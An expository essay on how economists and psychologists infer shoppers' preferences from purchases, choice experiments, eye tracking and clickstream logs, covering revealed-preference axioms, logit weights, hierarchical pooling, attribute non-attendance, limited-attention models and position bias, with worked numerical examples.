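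Samuelson's condition rules out a direct contradiction of this kind between two baskets. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker extended it to rule out contradictions in longer chains, such as purchases that rank A above B, B above C and C above A. His version does not allow for ties. Sydney Afriat (1967) and Hal Varian (1982) used a looser condition, which Varian named the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP). It allows a shopper to be indifferent between baskets, but if a chain of purchases ranks A at least as high as B, she must never buy B when A is strictly cheaper.

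Afriat proved that a finite set of purchases satisfies GARP exactly when some utility function fits it. *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) gives a proof. A utility function assigns a number to every basket, and it fits if each basket the shopper bought has a number at least as high as that of any other basket she could have afforded at the time. The function must also rise when she gets more of everything. Otherwise, a function that gave every basket the same number would fit any purchases.

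Afriat also proposed a measure of how badly a shopper fails, the critical cost efficiency index. It is the largest fraction of her spending at which the contradictions disappear. For the woman buying coffee and tea, it is 0.8. If we shrink her budget from $5 to $4 each week, the basket she turned down would cost her whole budget, and she may be indifferent between the two baskets. Another measure is how much money a trader could make from her. He could buy each basket in the week when it costs $4 and sell it to her in the week when she pays $5, making $2 on her $10 of spending.

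Most real shoppers contradict themselves a little. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examined 24 months of meat and vegetable purchases by 1,055 frequent customers of a supermarket chain in southern China. Only 15.5 per cent of the customers had no GARP violations, but the average efficiency index was 0.946. In simulations of shoppers who divided the same budgets at random, only 6.2 per cent of scores exceeded 0.9.

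Chen and colleagues found less evidence of consistency in a stricter comparison. They shuffled each customer's monthly divisions of spending among the 24 months and checked how often the shuffled history was more consistent than the real one. By the usual 5 per cent standard, they could distinguish only about 23 per cent of customers from random choosers, compared with 77 per cent of the same people in an investment experiment. The other customers did not necessarily shop at random. If a customer spends nearly the same share on meat every month, shuffling barely changes her history, so the comparison can't detect her consistency.

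Customers who were consistent in one setting also did not tend to be consistent in another. Scores from different years correlated at only 0.11 to 0.19, and scores from different food categories at −0.05 to 0.17. Supermarket scores had no clear correlation with scores from the investment experiment. The correlations within the supermarket rose when Chen and colleagues made stronger assumptions about the form of people's preferences, so part of the instability may come from GARP's weak assumptions.

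Even a perfect score doesn't show which features of a product matter to the shopper. A man who buys one coffee and one tea every week without looking at the prices satisfies GARP because his basket never changes. Suppose his neighbour checks the prices and buys two packets of whichever drink is cheaper and one of the other. If one drink costs $1 and the other $2 each week, she also satisfies GARP, because she spends $4 and the basket she turned down would have cost $5.

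*Measuring Hidden Consumer Heterogeneity with Revealed Preferences* (2025) shows the same weakness in the purchases of 480 American households over 26 months. A GARP test of each pair of households found almost every pair compatible, although a finer method found that their preferences differed considerably. Missing prices make the tests even easier to pass. *When Does Static Willingness to Pay Mislead?* (2026) applies such tests to cereal purchases by 2,282 households and counts a household as passing if at least one way of filling in the missing prices makes its purchases consistent, so the reported pass rates are upper bounds.

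### From purchases to weights

To estimate how much price and quality matter, an economist has to describe each product by its features and assume how those features combine. The simplest assumption is that they add up. For a packet of coffee with a price in dollars and a quality rating in stars, let

V = −a × price + b × stars,

where a and b are the shopper's attribute weights. If she always bought the coffee with the highest V, a single exception would refute the model. Real shoppers make many exceptions, because they want a change, have a guest coming or misread a label. The economist therefore adds a random amount to each product's V and assumes that the shopper buys whichever product has the highest total.

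The choice probabilities depend on the shape of the random part. Brunner, Heiss and Schmidt (2026), in *Dynamic Consumer Demand at Large Scale*, use the standard assumption, which goes back to Daniel McFadden's work in the 1970s. Each product's random amount is an independent draw from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve. The probability of choosing product j is then

P(j) = exp(V of j) ÷ the sum of exp(V) over all the products on offer.

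This is the logit model. When there are only two products, the logarithm of the odds of choosing one over the other equals the difference between their values of V.

Suppose Ana's weights are −0.4 per dollar and 2 per star, and Ben's are −0.2 and 1. Each repeatedly chooses between two coffees, one of which has an extra star and costs more.

| Extra price of the better coffee | Ana buys it | Ben buys it |
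|---|---|---|
| $2 | 77% | 65% |
| $5 | 50% | 50% |
| $8 | 23% | 35% |

An economist could calculate Ana's weights from her percentages alone. At $2 extra, the log odds are ln(0.77 ÷ 0.23), or about 1.2, which must equal b − 2a. At $8 extra they are −1.2, which must equal b − 8a. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 6a = 2.4, so a is 0.4 and b is 2. With many products and irregular prices, a computer searches for the weights that make the observed purchases most probable.

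Dividing b by a gives the shopper's willingness to pay for a star. If a coffee gains one star and its price rises by w dollars, V stays the same when b = a × w, so w = b ÷ a. This ratio is 2 ÷ 0.4 = $5 for Ana and 1 ÷ 0.2 = $5 for Ben. Each is as likely to buy one coffee as the other when the extra star costs $5, as the table shows.

These estimates require price and quality to vary separately. If every extra star cost $5, it would change V by b − 5a. That is zero for Ana, for Ben and for someone who cares about neither price nor quality, so all three would be equally likely to choose any of the coffees. We could learn from their purchases that b is five times a, but not the value of either. A sale on the better coffee would separate Ana from the shopper who cares about neither, because only Ana would buy more of it.

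### Why raw weights cannot be compared between people

Ana's price weight is twice Ben's, but that doesn't mean price matters twice as much to her. The logit formula assumes that the random part of each choice has a fixed size, and a weight measures a feature's effect relative to that size. Ben may care half as much as Ana about both price and quality, or he may care as much as she does but choose with twice as much randomness, because he shops in a hurry or often buys for other people. Both explanations would produce the same percentages in the table.

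Willingness to pay avoids the problem, because the size of the random part affects both weights equally and cancels out of the ratio. But the ratio doesn't show how strongly price and quality influence a person's choices relative to the random part. A third shopper, Carl, has weights of −0.02 for price and 0.1 for quality. He too would pay $5 for a star, yet when the better coffee costs only $2 more, he buys it about 51.5 per cent of the time, hardly more often than if he chose at random. His ratio is also sensitive to small errors in the estimated weights. If an economist estimated his price weight as −0.01 instead of −0.02, his apparent willingness to pay would double to $10.

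How long a person takes to decide may help to measure the strength of a preference. In *Humans can infer social preferences from decision speed alone*, Bavard, Stuchlý and colleagues (2024) point out that a single choice shows which option a person prefers but little about how strongly. They add that a fast decision suggests a strong preference and a slow one suggests doubt. A till does not record how long a shopper stood in front of the shelf, but a website could record something similar.

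The price weight also reflects more than a preference for low prices. *Neither Consent nor Property* (2025), which models buyers in a market for data, treats each buyer's price weight as a summary of several causes, including tight budgets, the cost of searching and differences in information. A willingness to pay $5 for a star therefore describes how someone trades money for quality in that shop, which may come from a standing priority about price or from a lack of money.

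### Estimating the weights of one household

Ana's percentages came from an unlimited number of choices, but a real household may have bought coffee only eight times. If it chose the better coffee every time, the logit model would fit best with an infinitely large difference in V, which is absurd. In the 1990s, marketing researchers dealt with this by estimating all households together. Allenby and Rossi explain in *Hierarchical Bayes* that the method uses information about each person from both that person's own responses and the distribution of everyone's responses.

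Invented figures show how the two combine. Suppose price weights average −0.4 across all households, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and one household's few purchases, taken alone, suggest a weight of −1.0 with a standard error of 0.4. If both the spread and the error follow a normal curve, the household's own figure receives a share of

0.2² ÷ (0.2² + 0.4²) = 0.2,

and the average receives the other 0.8. The combined estimate is −0.52. With sixteen times as many purchases, the standard error would fall to 0.1, the household's own share would rise to 0.8, and the estimate would be −0.88.

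This makes estimates more accurate on average, but less accurate for unusual households with short histories. A household whose true weight is −1.0 will get an estimate near the average until it has bought a lot of coffee. An estimate near the average can therefore mean either that the household is typical or that the shop has little data on it.

Peter Rossi, Robert McCulloch and Greg Allenby calculated what such estimates were worth to a marketer in *The Value of Purchase History Data in Target Marketing* (1996). They compared sending every household the same coupon with tailoring its value to each household's estimated weights. Tailoring coupons using even fairly short purchase histories produced a gain in net revenue 2.5 times as large as the uniform coupon's. With data from only one purchase occasion, the gain was 50 per cent larger than the uniform coupon's.

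A single purchase is useful to a marketer because he can be wrong about many households and still profit, as long as his guesses are better than chance across thousands of them. Someone who wants to know whether one woman looks for low prices cannot average out the errors this way. The 50 per cent gain is possible even if the estimates are badly wrong for most households.

Pooling can also hide differences between people. *Sequential Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Heterogeneity* (2026) analyses cola purchases by sorting households into hidden types with different preferences. Among low-income households, a permanent 1 per cent rise in the price of regular Coca-Cola would eventually reduce its market share by an estimated 1.93 per cent. But price sensitivity differed greatly between types, and some hardly reacted to the price. The paper suggests that these households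 are probably loyal to the brand. An analyst who applied the group's figure to a loyal household would infer a concern for price that its purchases do not show.

### How accurate recent estimates are

Recent work pools information across kinds of product as well as across households. *Bayesian Machine Learning Methods For Large Scale Demand Estimation* (Schmidt, 2026) compared two ways of doing this, on simulated shoppers and then on supermarket scanner data. The mixed logit model gives each household its own price weight but assumes that each product's basic appeal is the same for everyone. The factor model gives each household a short list of hidden scores and each product a matching list of numbers. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives the household's liking for the product, and a further list gives its sensitivity to the product's price. Because the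 same household scores apply in every category, a household's yoghurt purchases can help estimate how it will react to the price of coffee.

In Schmidt's simulations, the factor model's predictions improved as the number of categories grew, but the mixed logit's did not. On the real purchases, the factor model again predicted better and ran faster. Schmidt had to use an approximation to estimate the factor model on these purchases because the most accurate method in the simulations was too slow for the full dataset.

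Predicting purchases is easier than estimating priorities. A model that learned only which brand each household usually buys could predict what households buy on most shopping trips and still have the price weights wrong. Brunner and colleagues, who use a similar factor model, note that in models that leave out habit, its effects tend to appear as indifference to price. Including habit in their simulations raised the estimated sensitivity to price.

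The hidden scores cannot serve as a list of priorities either. An analyst can rotate the scores, mixing one with another, and rotate the products' numbers to match, without changing any predicted purchase, so no score has a fixed meaning such as "looks for low prices". Brunner and colleagues leave the rotation undetermined because they want predictions and price sensitivities, which are the same under any rotation. To learn a household's priorities, a researcher would have to calculate its price weight for each product, then check whether the weights are high throughout the shop or only in some aisles.

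Nobody knows a real household's true weights, so researchers test how well they can recover weights using simulated shoppers whose weights they set. *AMXL-z* (2026), a study of where drivers charge electric cars, includes such a test. In two of the models it compared, observing more choices per person brought the estimated tastes closer to the true ones. A third model, TasteNet, cannot update its estimate of a person from that person's repeated choices, and its typical error stayed at about 0.21 however many choices were supplied. A longer purchase history therefore improves an individual estimate only if the model uses the history to learn about that individual, rather than about similar people. The simulated drivers also chose by the kind of rule that the models assume, and real drivers may not.

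### How people judge the evidence in a choice

Ordinary people make similar inferences. A guest who sees his host choose the only dish with aubergine may conclude that she likes aubergine, but he will be less sure if it was also the only dish with chips. Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017), in *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, tested whether people reason about such choices as if they were inverting the logit model. In inverse decision-making, an observer starts with beliefs about how much a person might like each thing. He then works out how probable her choice would be under each possibility, and raises his belief in the possibilities that made it more probable.

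They give a simplified example in which each sweet has a utility of either 1 or 2, with a 40 per cent chance of 2. The utility of a bag is the sum of the utilities of its sweets. The table shows the probability that sweet X has a utility of 2 after different choices, and the likelihood ratio that each result implies.

| Observed choice | Probability that X has the high utility | Likelihood ratio |
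|---|---|---|
| X and A, instead of X and B | 40% | 1.0 |
| X and A, instead of B | 45% | 1.2 |
| X, instead of A | 51% | 1.6 |
| X, instead of A or B | 56% | 1.9 |

When both bags contain X, the choice between them gives no evidence about how much the person wants X. If the chosen bag also contains A, the person may have wanted A, or just more sweets. Choosing X is stronger evidence of wanting it when the person turns down more single sweets for it. A record of only what the person took would show "X and A" in each of the first two rows and "X" in each of the last two.

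In the first experiment, 85 American undergraduates received cards showing 47 such choices and ranked them by how strongly each suggested a preference for X. Some saw bags of sweets, while others saw sets of electric shocks and judged tolerance for shock X instead. The model's ranking correlated with the average human ranking at 0.98 for sweets and 0.90 for shocks.

Jern and colleagues also tested simpler rules. Ranking the choices by how probable each would be if the person liked X best gave a correlation of −0.51 for sweets. That rule fails because it ignores other explanations for a choice. A person offered only one bag is certain to take it whether she likes X best or hates it. Ranking the choices by how surprising they were did better, with a correlation of 0.74, though it also went wrong when every bag contained X.

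The logit model's closest rival was a checklist of ten features of each choice, such as how many bags the person turned down. The researchers fitted the checklist to some of the choices and tested it on others, where it averaged 0.77 for sweets and 0.69 for shocks. A version designed to avoid overfitting reached 0.85 and 0.88, so the logit model's advantage is clear for sweets but slight for shocks. For 21 of the 39 participants who judged shocks, a single checklist item matched the logit model, so many of them may have used a simple rule of thumb.

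The second experiment, with 160 online participants, included a puzzle that the psychologist Darren Newtson had left unsolved in 1974. Lee takes a bag containing X and A and turns down two other bags of two sweets each. Rachel takes X alone and turns down two single sweets. Newtson's principles don't settle which of them likes X more. Lee gave up more, which suggests that he does, but he also got A, which suggests that he may not. The model slightly favours Rachel, because even someone who loves X might have found a better pair than X and A among the bags that Lee turned down. Participants also favoured Rachel.

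In the third experiment, 30 participants treated repeated choices as stronger evidence than a single one. This makes sense only if choices are partly random, since someone who always takes what she likes best would choose the same way every time. With the figures from the table, the probability that X has a high utility for a person is 51 per cent after she chooses it over A once and about 70 per cent after she does so three times. The calculation assumes she decides afresh each time. If she repeated her first choice out of habit, the later choices would add no evidence, just as a colleague who only repeats another's opinion adds no evidence to a reputation.

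Children seem to make such inferences early. *The Child as Econometrician* uses the same kind of economic model to explain results from several studies of young children. *A Rational Framework for Group-Based Selective Social Learning* cites evidence that children recognise by about 18 months that other people's preferences can differ from their own.

These findings concern how people weigh evidence. The experiments could not test whether the participants' conclusions were true, because the people choosing sweets were imaginary. The logit model can also mislead an observer who follows it. Jern and colleagues give the example of a commuter who drives to work although she could take a red bus or an identical blue one. An observer using the model would count two rejected alternatives and infer a stronger liking for driving than if there had been one bus, although both buses offer the same journey.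 Similarly, if a supermarket sells one coffee under two labels, an analyst who knows only the labels would overestimate how much a shopper likes whatever she bought instead.

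## Telling which features a person ignores

The price weights calculated for Ana and Ben assume that both noticed the price and quality of every coffee on offer. Real shoppers often ignore a feature, which economists call attribute non-attendance, and they overlook many products. A shopper whose estimated price weight is close to zero may not care about price, but there are other possible explanations, such as not having looked at the prices.

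An analyst could estimate a price weight near zero for each of four invented shoppers. Dora never looks at prices. Emil reads every price label but ignores the prices. Fay's local shop charges between $6.00 and $6.20 for every coffee. Gus sets a shopping website to hide everything above $7, then buys the best-rated coffee that remains.

Dora and Emil have no standing priority about price. Gus has a strong one, but he acts on it before he starts comparing coffees. Marketing researchers use the term "consideration set" for the options a person notices and compares. If the analyst looks only at Gus's consideration set, price will hardly seem to affect his choice. If she counts every coffee on the site as an option, he will seem very sensitive to price, because he never buys an expensive one.

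Fay's purchases reveal almost nothing about her. Even Ana would buy the cheaper of two equally good coffees only 52 per cent of the time if their prices differed by 20 cents. An analyst would need about 2,500 such purchases to tell 52 per cent from 50 with reasonable confidence. In a case like Fay's, the warning sign is a wide margin of error around the estimate.

Dora and Emil buy the same things, so we cannot tell them apart from their receipts. Evidence of where they looked would help, and so would a large sign listing the prices. The sign might change what Dora buys but would make no difference to Emil.

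### Sorting people by what they ignore

Most research on non-attendance uses choice experiments, in which people choose repeatedly between products described by a few features. Analysts then use a latent-class model to infer from those choices which features each person ignored. The classes are called "latent" because the analyst cannot observe who belongs to which one.

The analyst first lists the combinations of features a person might ignore. If coffees differ in price, quality and brand, a person can use or ignore each feature, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 classes. For the class that ignores only price, the analyst fixes the price weight at zero and estimates the weights for quality and brand. The classes range from people who use all three features to people who use none and so choose at random.

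A computer then estimates the weights and the class sizes together from everyone's choices. Six features give 64 classes, which is a lot to estimate from a small sample. Researchers therefore often assume that ignoring one feature doesn't change how likely a person is to ignore another. They can then calculate the size of every class from six probabilities, one for each feature.

The last step is to work out which class a particular person probably belongs to:

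P(class | her choices) = (size of class × P(her choices | class)) ÷ the sum of the same product over all classes.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 30 per cent of shoppers ignore price and give each star of quality a weight of 2. The other 70 per cent have Ana's weights, which are −0.4 per dollar and 2 per star. One shopper has three chances to buy a coffee with an extra star for $8 more, and she takes all three. In the logit model, someone who ignores price would buy the better coffee 88 per cent of the time, and would do so three times running with a probability of about 0.68. For someone with Ana's weights, that probability is only about 0.012. The probability that the shopper ignores price is therefore

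(0.3 × 0.68) ÷ (0.3 × 0.68 + 0.7 × 0.012) = 0.96.

If the better coffee had cost only $2 more, the same three purchases would have given a probability of 39 per cent, because Ana would often have made them too.

This calculation goes wrong for people who care a little about price. A shopper with a price weight of −0.05 has a 58 per cent chance of buying the better coffee all three times when it costs $8 extra. If she did, the model would give a 96 per cent probability that she ignores price, because it has no class for people like her. In fact, she would pay only up to about $40 for the extra star.

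Hess, Stathopoulos and colleagues (2013), in *It's not that I don't care, I just don't care very much*, tested how much this confusion matters. In three sets of choice data, they replaced the weight fixed at zero with one that the model could estimate freely. The freer model fitted better and implied much less non-attendance, or none. Keeping the zero class but letting everyone else's weights vary from person to person also reduced the estimated non-attendance substantially. They mention an earlier study in which the standard model had implied that 90 per cent of people ignored cost.

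The difference between giving price a tiny weight and giving it none may be unimportant when judging whether price is a priority for someone. It does matter for claims about where people look, because a shopper who gives price even a tiny weight must have seen the prices.

*Non-Attendance to Attribute Non-Attendance in Stated Preference Research* (Hindsley, Morgan and Whitehead, 2026) cites a review of 32 articles in which the share of people ignoring cost averaged 30 per cent and ranged from 0 to 78. Given what Hess and colleagues found, some of those people probably cared slightly about cost. Of 70 choice experiments published in six environmental economics journals between 2021 and 2025, 48 did not mention non-attendance.

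Ignoring the possibility that people disregard some features can distort estimates in either direction. Hindsley and colleagues reanalysed a survey of 485 anglers who had chosen between charter-boat trips. They added a class for anglers who ignored every feature, and the model assigned 45 per cent of the sample to it. The estimated willingness to pay for a captain with a known reputation rose from $372 to $513, while the estimate for a full-day trip instead of a half-day one fell from $424 to $338.

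### Asking people and tracking their eyes

A researcher can also ask people which features they ignored, either after each choice or at the end. In *Attribute Non-Attendance as an Information Processing Strategy in Stated Preference Choice Experiments*, Lew and Whitehead review several studies in which the answers matched the inferred patterns poorly. In one study, people who said they had ignored a feature still reacted to it, though generally less than other people did. They may have meant that the feature was unimportant to them, or they may have ignored it only in some choices.

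In *Attending to the reasons for attribute non-attendance in choice experiments*, Alemu, Mørkbak and colleagues (2013) asked people why they had ignored a feature. Some said it did not matter to them. Others said they had wanted to make the choices easier, but their choices indicated that they had not ignored the feature completely. Still others gave reasons that amounted to a protest, and their choices contained essentially no information about their preferences. An observer who hears only "I ignored the price" cannot tell which reason applies, so it is worth asking why.

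Eye tracking avoids relying on people's memories. *Inferring Attribute Non-Attendance Using Eye Tracking in Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis* (Yegoryan, Guhl and Klapper, 2018) combined it with a latent-class model, using data from two earlier experiments with students at European universities. In one, 59 students made 12 choices between three coffee makers, with the option of choosing none. In the other, 70 students made 20 choices between four laptops. Every product had six features. The researchers counted how often each student's gaze rested on each feature, adjusted the counts for how much that student looked at everything, and used them in the model to predict which features the student took into account.

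Every student looked at all six features at some point. But by the model's estimate, most students used only three features to choose a coffee maker and four to choose a laptop, and almost nobody used all six. So these students were more like Emil, who reads the price but doesn't use it, than like Dora, who never looks at it. Some of them may have looked at a feature only in the first few choices. The model could not detect this, because it assumed that each student used the same features throughout.

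Students who looked at a feature more were more likely to use it. All of them used price when choosing a coffee maker, but some ignored it when choosing a laptop, even though the laptop experiment gave them a real stake in their choices.

Adding the eye-tracking data improved the model's fit and made each student's class assignment more certain. It also changed the most likely class for 47 per cent of the students in the coffee-maker experiment and 67 per cent in the laptop experiment. One student's choices alone suggested that she used only the price and perhaps the cost per cup, but with the eye-tracking data, the most likely pattern was price and design. The broad results for each group changed much less. Choices alone may therefore be enough to estimate how many people ignore a feature, but they leave it quite uncertain whether a given person does.

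Looking is also hard to define. Lew and Whitehead describe one study that counted a person as having looked at a feature only if she fixed her gaze on it at least twice, for at least 200 milliseconds each time. Another study used minimum times from zero to two seconds, and the proportion of people who seemed to ignore a feature changed with the minimum. There is evidence that people can use a price after barely glancing at it, perhaps because a number is quick to read. A researcher using an eye tracker could therefore mistake someone who reads prices quickly for someone like Dora.

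### Real and imaginary money

In many choice experiments, people spend imaginary money and lose nothing by ignoring the price. Mohr and Whitehead (2023), in *External Validity of Inferred Attribute Non-Attendance*, tested whether real money makes people more attentive. They had 138 students act as producers. In each of 16 rounds, a student decided whether to produce each of three units, given the selling price, the cost of fuel and the price of the pollution permit that each unit required. In half of the rounds, students received two free permits, but they could sell any they didn't use, so using a permit still cost them its price.

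Seventy students received their profits in cash, and the average payoff was $22. The other 68 received only a fee for turning up. Because everything was in dollars, a student who wanted the highest profit should have weighted equally a dollar spent on fuel, a dollar spent on a permit and a dollar forgone by not selling a permit.

With imaginary profits, the best model put 42 per cent of students in a class that ignored the cost of permits, whether they had to buy them or could have sold them. With real profits, fixing the weights on permit costs at zero made the model fit worse, so Mohr and Whitehead found no statistical evidence that students ignored these costs. The contrast is less clear because 32 per cent of students with real profits still belonged to a class whose reactions to permit costs were too weak to distinguish from zero. None of the weights that the researchers could compare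 differed significantly between the two groups.

This result may be partly due to the narrow range of permit prices, which varied only between $2 and $4, while selling prices varied between $2 and $11. As with Fay's coffee, a weak reaction to a cost is harder to detect when the cost hardly changes.

Even the more attentive students with real profits reacted 2.5 times as strongly to the price of a permit they had to buy as to the price of one they could have sold. They presumably wanted the money from a sale as much as any other money. A person can therefore fail to react to something that serves one of her goals, and an observer would be wrong to conclude that she did not care about it.

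### Options that go unnoticed

*Influence of non-attendance on choices with varying complexity* reports two eye-tracking experiments, with 109 and 117 participants. People ignored some products entirely, and they ignored more features when there were more products to choose from.

*Revealed Attention* (Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay, 2012) shows how a record of purchases can sometimes reveal which products a shopper noticed. Suppose a shop sells up to three brands of coffee, called Amber, Birch and Cedar, and a shopper buys as follows.

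| In stock | She buys |
|---|---|
| Amber, Birch, Cedar | Amber |
| Amber, Birch | Amber |
| Birch, Cedar | Birch |
| Amber, Cedar | Cedar |

In the first row she picks Amber when Cedar is available, and in the last row she picks Cedar when Amber is available. These purchases would contradict each other if she always noticed every brand. Masatlioglu and colleagues suppose instead that she has a fixed ranking and picks the highest-ranked brand she notices. Their one assumption about her attention is that removing a product she has not noticed does not change which other products she notices.

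Between the first row and the last, the shop runs out of Birch, which she was not buying anyway, and she switches from Amber to Cedar. If she had not noticed Birch, she would have kept comparing the same brands and bought Amber again, so she must have noticed Birch when all three brands were in stock. Since she bought Amber then, she prefers Amber to Birch.

The purchases do not show where she ranks Cedar. She may like Cedar best but overlook it whenever Birch is in stock. Or she may like it least and buy it in the last row only because she overlooks Amber there. Both explanations fit all four rows and rank Amber above Birch.

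Masatlioglu and colleagues prove that linking these comparisons into chains gives every preference that can be inferred under their assumption. For example, if the shopper prefers Amber to Birch and Birch to a fourth brand, she also prefers Amber to the fourth brand. If a chain leads back to the brand it started from, the model is wrong about her.

Their method can show that a customer prefers product x to product y even though she never buys x while y is in stock, which seems to suggest the opposite. In one of their examples, she visits only the first aisle of a supermarket. The shop keeps y there and moves x in from the second aisle only when y has sold out. When y and z are both in the first aisle, she buys z. When y sells out and x takes its place, she buys x. When z sells out as well, product t moves into the first aisle and she buys t. The first switch implies that she prefers z to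 y, and the second that she prefers x to z, so she prefers x to y.

The method learns only from changes of this kind. If a shopper's choices never contradict each other, an analyst can't tell from them whether she compared every product or noticed only the ones she bought. A choice could also change for a simpler reason, such as the shopper wanting something different that day, so the analyst would need to see the same switch several times.

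The assumption about attention can fail on a crowded shelf. A shopper who notices only a few packets might overlook Birch, then notice Cedar for the first time when Birch's removal leaves a gap. *Attention Overload* (Cattaneo, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) instead assumes that a product never gets less attention when it has fewer rivals. The paper allows attention to vary by chance, but in the simplest case a shopper who notices a brand among three will also notice it among two.

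This assumption leads to a different conclusion about the coffee shopper. She bought Amber when there were three brands, so she must also have noticed it when only Amber and Cedar were in stock. She bought Cedar then, so she prefers Cedar to Amber. This assumption alone does not show where Birch ranks, but if both assumptions hold, her full ranking is Cedar, Amber, Birch. The conclusion drawn from the same purchases depends on how the analyst thinks attention works.

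The way a person narrows down her options may be better evidence of her priorities than her final choice. Masatlioglu and colleagues list several screening rules that satisfy their assumption, including comparing only the three cheapest suppliers and considering only the first page of search results. Comparing the three cheapest suppliers is good evidence that a buyer prioritizes price, whereas stopping at the first page may only save time. An analyst could look for the price rule when a new, cheaper supplier enters the market. A buyer who follows the rule will stop buying from a supplier that drops from third cheapest to fourth, even though its price and quality have not changed.

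### When information redirects attention

Economists sometimes estimate what people care about by giving them new information about a feature and watching how their choices change. Conlon (2025), in *Inattention, Information Provision, and (Failures of) Revealed Preference*, explains why this can mislead. If price and quality each change by one unit, a shopper's reaction to price, divided by her reaction to quality, equals

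(weight of price ÷ weight of quality) × (change she believes in for price ÷ change she believes in for quality) × (attention to price ÷ attention to quality).

A person who reacts weakly to a price change may not care about the price, may not know it has changed, or may not be thinking about it. Giving her information can change what she pays attention to as well as what she believes.

Conlon tested this in an online experiment with 590 participants, who made 80 choices between two ways of earning a bonus. One option was worth the total of six parts: pennies, nickels, dimes and three coloured boxes. Five of the parts varied between choices, each by up to 20 cents. A cent was worth the same whichever part it came from, so Conlon knew how much weight each part should have had. Yet participants reacted most to one part and between 25 and 89 per cent less to the others. The pattern was very similar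 among participants who could correctly state what every part was worth.

Some participants then began to see a reminder of what one part was worth, such as how much 12 pennies would add to the bonus. Most of them already knew the value, and Conlon had told them that the reminder was chosen at random. They still reacted 69 per cent more strongly to that part and about 10 per cent less strongly to the others.

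The other choice, Option A, combined a fixed sum with a lottery. On average, participants thought they had a 27 per cent chance of winning the lottery, when the true chance was about 10 per cent. Telling them the true odds made them 5.1 percentage points more likely to choose Option A, even though the odds were worse than they had thought. A message that mentioned the lottery without the odds raised that likelihood by 9.1 points. Participants had partly forgotten the lottery, and both messages reminded them of it. A researcher who looked only at the effect of announcing the odds might wrongly conclude that people prefer lotteries with worse odds.

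A common precaution, giving everyone a message about the same feature and varying only the value it states, did not solve the problem. Participants seemed to care about boxes 31 per cent as much as coins when the messages were about a coin, and 147 per cent as much when the messages were about a box. The correct figure was 100 per cent. Conlon came within 11 per cent of it by comparing reactions to coins among people reminded of a coin with reactions to boxes among people reminded of a box. That comparison works if both reminders attract equal attention, which Conlon could check only because the true weights were known.

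"Lowest price" signs in a shop, or questions about price at the start of a survey, could prompt someone to consider price when she otherwise seldom does. To learn whether price is one of her standing priorities, an observer should also look at what she buys when nothing is drawing her attention to it.

### What moves a person in each context

The philosophers Franz Dietrich and Christian List have a more general theory of which properties of the options motivate a person. In *A Reason-Based Theory of Rational Choice* (2013) and later papers, they explain a choice by the set of properties that motivate the person, which can differ from one context to another, and her ranking of combinations of properties, which stays the same. She compares options only by the motivating properties they have, and picks the one whose combination she ranks highest.

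Suppose a man buys coffee for himself on Mondays and as a present for his aunt at Christmas. Price and taste motivate him on Mondays, while taste and attractive packaging motivate him at Christmas. He may buy a cheap, plain packet on Monday and an expensive, pretty packet of the same coffee at Christmas, even though his ranking hasn't changed.

In Dietrich and List's theory, such a person must meet two conditions. He must be indifferent between options that have the same motivating properties. And if a new property begins to motivate him, his preference between two options that both lack it must stay the same. They prove that, given a technical assumption about which sets of properties can motivate him, a single ranking of combinations of properties can explain his preferences exactly when he meets both conditions.

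On this theory, an observer could look for his reasons by offering him two coffees that differ only in price. If he reliably takes the cheaper one on Mondays but shows no preference when buying the present, price motivates him in the first context but not the second. She could then test packaging the same way. Once she knew which properties motivated him in each context and how he ranked their combinations, she could predict his choice between coffees he had never seen. A property that motivates someone whenever a certain kind of situation recurs is close to a standing priority, although the theory does not require that he seek it out.

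Some properties in the theory depend on what else is available. The economist Amartya Sen discussed people who avoid taking the largest slice of cake out of politeness. Suppose a guest takes the medium slice when there is also a large and a small one, but takes the small slice when the large one is gone. Her choices look inconsistent if only size matters, but they make sense if she wants cake and doesn't want to take the largest slice available.

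Masatlioglu and colleagues' model of limited attention also fits these choices. In that model, she noticed the large slice but preferred the medium one, then switched to the small slice because she had overlooked something on one of the two occasions. An observer could test the two explanations by offering her all three slices when nobody else wants any. If she then takes the large one, politeness is the better explanation.

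## What clicks and browsing show, and what they miss

A till records only the coffee Gus bought. The shopping website also records the $7 limit he set before comparing coffees. Besides his searches and the pages he opened, a detailed log might include how long he spent on each page and what he put in his basket and took out again.

Suppose, using invented figures, that 30 per cent of shoppers who look for low prices set a price limit and 3 per cent of other shoppers do, which gives a likelihood ratio of 10. If one shopper in five looks for low prices, seeing a shopper set a limit raises the probability that she looks for low prices from 20 per cent to 71. In the earlier example, receipts full of cheap brands raised it only to 29. Not setting a limit is weaker evidence, because most shoppers who look for low prices don't set one either, and it lowers the probability from 20 per cent to 15.

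A log also contains evidence about the options a shopper turned down. Masatlioglu and colleagues had to infer from a switch between brands that their shopper had noticed Birch, but a website would have recorded whether she opened Birch's page. If she didn't, she may have overlooked Birch or read its price in the list of results and rejected it without clicking.

*Pre-Training Estimators for Structural Models* (2025) describes a type of economic model for interpreting such clicks. A shopper sees a list of products and can partly tell how much she would like each one. She learns the rest by opening its page. The first page she opens takes no effort, but each further page takes some. The model predicts which pages she opens, in what order, and what she buys. A product's place on the list can affect the effort of opening it, but not how much she likes it. If she scrolls down to open the fortieth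 coffee, she probably wanted something she could see in the list, such as its low price. Opening the coffee at the top is weaker evidence of what she wants because it takes less effort.

Many logs are less detailed. *A Latent-class Model for Estimating Product-choice Probabilities from Clickstream Data* (2016) used records of roughly 4 million customers of Recruit Lifestyle, a Japanese company. Each entry recorded a page view or a purchase, with details such as the time, customer and product. The model used how recently and how often a customer had viewed a product to estimate how likely she was to choose it. Someone who looks at the same coffee maker on six evenings is probably interested in it, but entries like these don't show whether she came back for its price, its design or its reviews.

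### Correcting for position

People click more on whatever is near the top of a page, partly because many of them never look further down. Researchers call this position bias. The simplest correction assumes that people click on an item when they see it and find it attractive, so that

share who click = share who see the item × share of those people who click.

An item's appeal is the share of visitors who click on it divided by the share who see it. If 80 per cent of all visitors see an item and 20 per cent of all visitors click on it, it scores 0.20 ÷ 0.80 = 0.25. If only 20 per cent see a second item and 10 per cent click on it, it scores 0.5. The second item received half as many clicks, but the people who saw it were twice as likely to click.

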